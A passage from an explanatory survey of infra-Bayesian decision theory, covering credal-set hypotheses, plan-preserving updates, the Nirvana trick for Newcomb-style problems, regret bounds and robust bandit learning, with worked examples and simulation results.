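An agent could in principle avoid these failures by estimating the value of policies instead of actions. If it took one box for a while and then both boxes for a while, it would see payoffs of 10 and then 5. The car company could likewise sell careful cars in one region and more assertive ones in another, and wait until drivers had adjusted. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work in which learners that estimate the value of policies directly eventually choose the best one available, but they think it remains to be seen how practical such methods are. There can be too many policies to evaluate,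 as in Markov games, and an early policy can permanently change how the environment responds. Aryal and colleagues also take these results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and do so with agents that use credal sets.

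## Worst-case learning when the environment depends on the policy, 2020 to 2026

To evaluate whole policies, an agent needs some idea of how its environment would respond to each one. If the environment contains people or programs at least as complicated as the agent, the agent cannot list every way they might respond, so its prior will probably lack a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true environment zero probability. Since 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for this situation in which a hypothesis can describe the environment only partially. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Brittany Gelb's introduction to the subject, traces the theory to Kosoy's research programme on AI alignment.

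### Hypotheses that leave something open

Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that an agent cannot even treat every environment as possible in its prior. Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, propose that it try to learn some property of the environment instead. Suppose an agent watches a sequence of digits in which every second digit is 0 and the others follow no rule it could work out. It can adopt the hypothesis "every second digit is 0", which is the credal set of all probability distributions with that property. The hypothesis is true, although it contains no forecast for the other digits.

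An agent can hold several hypotheses of this kind and give each a weight, as a Bayesian agent does. It averages over the hypotheses but assumes the worst case within each. If $\mathcal{C}_i(\pi)$ is the set of distributions over histories that hypothesis $i$ allows when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $U$ is the total payoff, the policy is worth

$$\sum_i w_i\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}_i(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_P[U].$$

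This is the Bayesian value if every set has a single member, and the maximin value if there is only one hypothesis. In the coin example, the woman can have a sure 70 or toss the coin. Tossing is worth $50+50q$, where $q$ is the probability that she will later take the 100. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be steady, with $q$ between 0.8 and 0.95, or weak, with $q$ between 0.1 and 0.4. The worst cases are 90 and 55, which average 72.5, more than the sure 70, so she tosses.

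*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* uses the term "belief function" for a rule that assigns a set to every policy, as $\mathcal{C}_i$ does. Diffractor and Vanessa prefer belief functions to sets of environments because two different sets of environments can lead to the same possible histories under every policy, in which case an agent could not distinguish the two sets from experience.

### An update that keeps the other branch

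An agent that conditions every distribution in its set may abandon its own plan, as happened in the bet on the silver and copper coins. To prevent this, Diffractor and Vanessa have the agent keep two extra numbers with every distribution $\mu$. The scale $\lambda$ records how much weight $\mu$ still has, and the offset $b$ records the expected payoff from cases that the agent's observations have ruled out. The value of a payoff function $f$ under this scaled measure is

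$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b.$$

At the start, $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$. Suppose the agent then observes an event $L$. Let $g$ be the payoff that its plan would have earned if $L$ had not happened, and let $\mathbf 1_L$ be 1 if $L$ happens and 0 otherwise. The agent removes the part of $\mu$ outside $L$, without scaling up the rest, and adds what the plan would have earned there to the offset:

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\longmapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu\,\mathbf 1_L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-\mathbf 1_L)\,g]\big).$$

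In the coin bet, accepting pays 3 if the copper coin lands heads, and declining pays 1. The probability of copper heads after silver heads is $k$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The agent plans to accept the bet whichever side the silver coin shows. If the silver coin shows heads, half of each distribution's weight remains. The offset is what she would have earned by accepting after tails, which is $\tfrac12\cdot3(1-k)=1.5(1-k)$. So accepting is worth $1.5k+1.5(1-k)=1.5$, and declining is worth $0.5+1.5(1-k)$.

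| After silver heads | Coins always differ ($k=0$) | No connection ($k=\tfrac12$) | Coins always match ($k=1$) | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Decline | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

She accepts, as she had planned. With ordinary conditioning, she declined because she feared the coins always differ. They still might, but the offset is largest in that case, since her plan would have paid 3 for certain after silver tails.

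Finally, the agent subtracts one constant from all the values and divides the results by another, which does not affect their order. A Bayesian agent has only one distribution, so the offset adds the same amount to every option and does not change its choice. It can therefore ignore the cases that did not occur. An agent with several hypotheses also multiplies the weight of each one by the amount still at stake under it, which is the difference between the guaranteed value of getting the highest payoff from now on and that of getting the lowest. If a hypothesis is a single distribution and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this difference is the probability of the observation, so the rule agrees with Bayes's.

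The update depends on the agent's plan. If she had meant to decline after silver tails, the offset would be 0.5 for every $k$. Accepting after heads would then guarantee 0.5 and declining would guarantee 1, so she should decline. The same coin and credal set can therefore lead to different choices, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected to this in earlier updates that preserve a plan. A defender can reply that the update keeps the agent's ranking of complete plans from before the toss, in which accepting after both results is best.

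The update also keeps the weaknesses of the original ranking. Suppose the silver coin lands heads and somebody offers to replace the bet with a certain 3. The agent's guarantee remains 1.5, because if the coins always match, she would have earned nothing after tails. She is therefore indifferent between the bet and its top prize, although the certain 3 is better for every $k$ below 1.

### Turning a prediction into a move by nature

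Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the opaque box contains 10 or nothing, the transparent box contains 1, and the predictor is always right. An agent that treats the prediction as an unknown state and applies the maximin rule takes both boxes, because they yield at least 1 and the opaque box alone might yield 0. The agent ignores that the prediction will match its policy.

Diffractor and Vanessa represent the environment's dependence on the agent's policy with a device they call the Nirvana trick. They construct one environment for each possible prediction of the agent's behaviour and put them all in the agent's set of environments. In each, the agent gets unlimited reward if it ever contradicts the prediction.

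| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 10 | Unlimited | 10 |
| Take both boxes | Unlimited | 1 | 1 |

Nature picks the environment that is worst for the agent, so it never picks one in which the prediction is false. One-boxing is therefore worth 10 and two-boxing is worth 1, so the maximin agent takes one box.

The same construction works for other policy-dependent environments. If the probability of each observation is $\mu(o_t,r_t\mid h_{t-1},a_t,\pi)$, one replaces $\pi$ with a fixed policy $\pi'$ and adds the unlimited reward for any action that $\pi'$ would not take. Doing this for every $\pi'$ gives a set of environments that respond only to actions. As long as nature avoids the environments whose $\pi'$ differs from the agent's policy, the agent's lowest value is the payoff its policy would earn in the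 original problem. The policy still affects the outcome because nature's choice of environment depends on it, as in any game against nature. The agent does not have to believe that the unlimited reward exists, since the reward, like Ortega and Lee's adversary, appears only in the calculation. In a later comment on the introduction, one of its authors says that the device has gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to a natural consequence of the mathematics.

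If contradicting a prediction earns an unlimited reward, the agent must not randomise. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between one box and both has an even chance of contradicting either prediction, so its expected payoff is unlimited in both environments. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore consider only deterministic policies. The agent can still toss a coin, but the coin is part of the environment, so the agent's hypotheses have to cover how it behaves, including whether it is biased or somebody can predict it. Diffractor and Vanessa see this as an advantage, because it covers cases like that of an absent-minded driver who has no coin.

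### When the agent never meets the false prediction

The device fails if a false prediction keeps the agent out of the situation in which it could contradict that prediction. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if he expects the agent to leave the small one after seeing the large one full. An agent that would do so should get 10. But nature can choose the environment in which the predictor expects it to take both. The large box is then empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets 1. This doesn't contradict the prediction, which was about what the agent would do on seeing the large box full. Leaving the small box when the large one is full therefore has the same lowest value as always taking both, 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the first policy, even though it is better.

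The employee who never gets the keys to the shop is in the same position. If his employer wrongly expects him to steal, he has no chance to show that she is wrong.

If the reward is truly unlimited, a small chance of error by the predictor repairs the device, because any chance of an unlimited reward outweighs any finite one. With a finite reward $N$, the chance of error has to be large enough. Suppose the large box is full 99 per cent of the time if the predictor expects the agent to take one box, and 1 per cent of the time otherwise. An agent that takes one box when the large one is full, and both when it is empty, actually earns $0.99\cdot10+0.01\cdot1=9.91$ on average. If nature chooses the false prediction, this agent gets $0.99+0.01N$, compared with a lowest value of 1.10 for an agent that always takes both boxes.

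| Reward for contradicting the prediction | Lowest value of taking one box when it is full | Lowest value of always taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 9.91 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 9.91 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 1.10 |
| 11 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

With $N=100$, the agent still makes the right choice but greatly undervalues it, and might pay too little for the chance to play. With $N=11$, the highest ordinary payoff in the problem, the agent is indifferent.

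The theory has two versions, which differ in the size of the reward. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* develops the version with an infinite reward, which covers more decision problems but makes the mathematics awkward. In the other version, the agent gets the highest ordinary reward in every later round, which is more elegant and fits better with theories of learning. An agent that uses a belief function can also represent the transparent boxes directly, by listing the histories that each policy leads to. But the problem then no longer has the form of a set of ordinary environments, and practical learning methods are easier to find for problems in that form.

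### Learning what nature is allowed to do

An agent can use the update and the device to plan with the hypotheses it has, but if it starts with many hypotheses, it also has to learn which are true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study this as a game of $T$ rounds. In each round, the learner chooses an action $a$, and nature chooses a probability distribution from the set $M(a)$ that the true hypothesis $M$ allows for that action. The learner sees an observation $o$ drawn from this distribution and computes its reward $r(a,o)$, a number between 0 and 1. Nature's choice can depend on everything that has happened so far and can change from round to round.

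Write $f_M(a)$ for the lowest expected reward that $M$ allows for action $a$. The learner's regret under $M$ is

$$R_T(M)=\max_{\theta}\Big(T\max_a f_M(a)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\Big),$$

where $\theta$ ranges over all the ways in which nature may behave under $M$. This compares the learner with somebody who knows the true hypothesis from the start but not what nature will do within it.

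An action in this game can be a policy for an episode of several steps, so a hypothesis can describe how an opponent responds to a policy. Suppose the learner plays the prisoner's dilemma in episodes of ten rounds, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. The true hypothesis is that the opponent plays tit-for-tat and starts over in every episode. Defecting in every round earns 14 per episode, while cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 32. The learner therefore has low regret only if it averages nearly 32, although constant defection would again have zero regret in the ordinary sense.

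Appel and Kosoy give another reason not to compare the learner with the best choice in hindsight. They cite an earlier theorem that in some problems of this kind, any learner's regret by that standard grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

A learner that plans for the worst can still benefit when conditions are favourable. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and a learner with low regret under all of them earns, in the long run, at least about as much as the highest amount that any true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose the farmer considers three hypotheses: that the chance of a dry year can be anything, that it is always at least 0.5, and that it is always at least 0.7. These guarantee her 52, 60 and 76 a year, respectively. If the chance is 0.8 every year, all three are true, and her long-run average will be about 76 or more.

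### What determines the speed of learning

Appel and Kosoy divide learning into two tasks. An estimator uses the history to produce a belief $\hat P$, which gives a distribution over observations for every action. The learner then chooses its next action at random, with probabilities $p$ that balance reward against information. It picks the $p$ that solves

$$\min_p\max_M\Big\{\max_{a'}f_M(a')-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[\hat f(a)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[D^2(\hat P(a),M(a))\big]\Big\}.$$

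Here $\hat f(a)$ is the expected reward of $a$ according to $\hat P$, and $D$ is the distance from $\hat P(a)$ to the nearest distribution that $M$ allows. The first two terms give the learner's loss if $M$ is true. The third term subtracts from this loss when the learner's actions will help distinguish $M$ from the learner's current belief. A hypothesis can then cause a large loss only if the learner is about to gather good evidence for or against it.

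If $d_\gamma$ is the solution of this problem for the least favourable belief, the difficulty of learning is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon=\min_{\gamma>0}\big\{\max(d_\gamma,0)+\gamma\varepsilon^2\big\},$$

which Appel and Kosoy call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how inaccurate the estimator still is. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimator's total squared error over the $T$ rounds is at most $\beta$ and it overestimates the total reward by at most $\alpha$. The regret is then at most

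$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad\text{with }\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

The limit on overestimation is necessary because a belief can agree with a true hypothesis and still overestimate the reward. If the hypothesis is that an action's reward is at least 0.7, a belief that the reward is 0.9 agrees with it, even if nature always gives 0.8.

Appel and Kosoy keep both kinds of error small with an estimator that works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who gains if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecast lies outside what the hypothesis allows. An extra, pessimistic bettor gains when the forecast reward is too high. The market sets its forecast so that the bettors' total wealth never grows. No bettor can therefore keep winning for long, which limits the errors a bettor could exploit. With 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta=0.01$, the total squared error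 is at most $\ln(200{,}000)$, or about 12.2, however long the game lasts.

Ignoring the cost of estimation, the results connect the coefficient to regret as follows:

| How the coefficient shrinks | Regret the learner can achieve | Regret no learner can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Like $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | The theorem gives no limit |
| Like $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Like $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

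The gap between the last two columns shows that the bounds are not exact, but they determine which problems are learnable, meaning that regret grows no faster than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. The learner achieves this if the coefficient shrinks like some power of $\varepsilon$ and the estimation errors grow slowly enough. No learner can achieve it if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$.

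Appel and Kosoy apply this to robust Markov decision processes, in which the agent moves between states and nature chooses every transition from a set. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $T$ episodes, their learner's regret grows like $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$, so the new one is lower in the long run, but it depends more heavily on the number of states. With both bounds on the same scale of rewards and constants ignored, the new one is lower only when $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions. The learner may also need far too much computing time, which Appel and Kosoy do not address.

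### Which robust bandits a computer can solve

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, look for learners whose computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of rounds. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly picks an option, called an arm, and learns about it from the result. In a robust bandit, a hypothesis gives a credal set for every arm.

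They find such a learner for a linear case. The arm $x$ and the outcome $y$ are points in two balls, the reward is a linear function of both, and a hypothesis requires the average outcome to satisfy

$$Cy+Bx+d=0.$$

For example, a company sets an advertising budget $x$ and observes its sales $y_1$ and $y_2$ in two regions. A hypothesis might fix average total sales at $10+2x$ but leave open how they divide between the regions. If sales in the second region are more profitable, the company plans for the least favourable division. Kosoy and Pathak also require that the outcomes a hypothesis allows include points inside the ball, not just on its boundary.

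Their simplest learner keeps a region of outcomes that it considers possible for each arm. For each block of $n$ rounds, it plays the arm with the best worst case in its current region. The region starts small, so the learner is at first optimistic about what nature may do. If the average outcome of a block falls outside the region, the learner enlarges it. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so this can happen in only about $\log n$ blocks. Such a block may add up to about $n$ to the regret, and any other block about $\sqrt n$. Over $T$ rounds the regret is roughly $n\log n+T/\sqrt n$, which is about $T^{2/3}$ for the best choice of $n$.

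An improved learner checks the average after every round and ends a block as soon as the evidence against its region is strong enough. This reduces the regret to about $\sqrt T$. Kosoy and Pathak show that no learner can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, and report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement while working from their notes. The learner does not need to discover options that nature never uses.

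Slightly different problems are NP-hard, so most computer scientists doubt that any method can solve them all in polynomial time. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all ways to divide a total among several alternatives), if the arms form a general polytope (a body with flat faces), or if the constraints also involve products with the arm. In each case, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard, so a fast planning method would not be enough by itself.

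### A working agent

Aryal and colleagues programmed the first infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. A credal set usually has infinitely many members, but the program stores only its corners, because the worst case always occurs at one of them. The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners. At every step, the program calculates the worst-case value of each policy on a finite list, follows the policy with the highest worst-case value, and updates. When its set contained a single scaled measure, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

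In their version of Newcomb's problem, the payoffs are again 10 and 1, but the predictor is imperfect. He reads the agent's policy, and his accuracy $c$ runs from 0.5 for pure guessing to 1. If the agent takes one box with probability $x$, he predicts one box with probability $x(2c-1)+(1-c)$. The agent's average payoff is then

$$10\big[x(2c-1)+(1-c)\big]+(1-x).$$

This rises with $x$ when $20c-11$ is positive, that is, when $c$ is above 0.55. In the simulations, the agent took one box above this threshold and both boxes below it. Bell and colleagues had shown that agents that learn the values of actions take both boxes even when the predictor reads their policy perfectly.

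The result shows the benefit of evaluating policies, but it provides little evidence about worst-case reasoning. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. The program also did not need the unlimited reward, because its beliefs could depend directly on the policy. Any agent that maximised the expression above would have made the same choices.

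### The trap bandit

Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues tests caution directly. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world the agent only has to find the better arm, while in a risky world the better-looking arm also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the two arrangements of the arms but not to the two kinds of world, whereas the Bayesian agents assign probabilities to both. The table shows the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent that always takes the arm with the highest expected reward.

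| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its probability of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Regret here is the expected loss compared with the best policy for the actual world. In the risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. When the prior was wrong, Thompson sampling hardly helped the Bayesian agent, which still had a median regret of 595.2.

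The figures imply that a run lasted 100 rounds and that each pull of the trap had a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the trap was worth about $0.7-10=-9.3$ per pull. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm looks better will avoid the trap if $0.7-10s$ is below 0.3, where $s$ is the probability it gives to a risky world, which means whenever $s$ is above 0.04. The Bayesian agent that failed was nearly certain of the opposite of the truth. One that considered the two kinds of world equally likely would also have avoided the trap.

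In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent lost 0.4 in almost every round by avoiding the better arm. The Bayesian agent risked a large loss in the one world in a hundred that was risky. That loss could be at most 960, so it added no more than 9.6 to the agent's average regret. With a good prior, the Bayesian agent therefore did better both on average and in the typical run.

### How much caution the sets require

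A critic could conclude that infra-Bayesian agents give up too much to avoid unlikely disasters. Aryal and colleagues concede that their regret bounds remain linear, so the agent may keep losing a fixed amount per round forever. This is consistent with the slower growth that Appel and Kosoy prove, because they measure regret against the most the agent can guarantee itself. In the trap bandit, an agent that regards both kinds of world as possible can guarantee itself an average of only 0.3 a round. If it earns 0.3, it has no regret by their standard, even if the world is safe and it could have earned 0.7.

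Savage's minimax regret rule also justifies the agent's caution in this example, since it leads to the same choice as the maximin rule. The agent's regret is 0.4 a round if it avoids the better-looking arm and the world is safe, but 9.6 a round if it pulls that arm and the world is risky.

Caution is harder to defend in another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change at every step. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. It would do so even if the first arm had given rewards more often for thousands of rounds. Aryal and colleagues call this correct, since an adversary might be trying to lure the agent away. But an agent can guard against this and still learn. Kosoy and Pathak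 note that robust bandits with finitely many arms reduce to the older problem of learning against an adversary, which rules such as Exp3 solve with low regret. In the long run, an agent using Exp3 would average nearly 0.4 at worst, and nearly 0.7 if the probabilities stayed at 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second.

The infra-Bayesian agent could also learn this if it had more hypotheses. Its single hypothesis allows anything within the two ranges at every step, so past payoffs can't count as evidence against any part of it. If it also considered the hypothesis that the first arm always pays with probability at least 0.6, a learner like Appel and Kosoy's would eventually average about 0.6 or more whenever that hypothesis was true. The agent's caution depends at least as much on which hypotheses it is given as on the maximin rule.

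The choice of sets also limits the guarantees. At least one hypothesis has to be true, so a weaker form of the grain of truth condition still applies. The agent can always satisfy it by including the hypothesis that anything may happen, but that hypothesis guarantees only the lowest possible payoff. Narrower hypotheses give stronger guarantees if true, but are more likely to be false. The hypotheses no longer have to describe the whole environment, but they still have to identify properties of it that are both true and useful.

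Appel and Kosoy's results are also limited to cases where the true hypothesis allows the same set of distributions for a given action in every round. If each round of the prisoner's dilemma is a separate round of their game, a hypothesis that covers an opponent who defects forever after the learner defects once must allow the opponent to cooperate or defect in any round, whatever the learner does. A learner that always defects then has no regret, even though it could have earned more by cooperating from the start, as could de Farias and Megiddo's algorithm.
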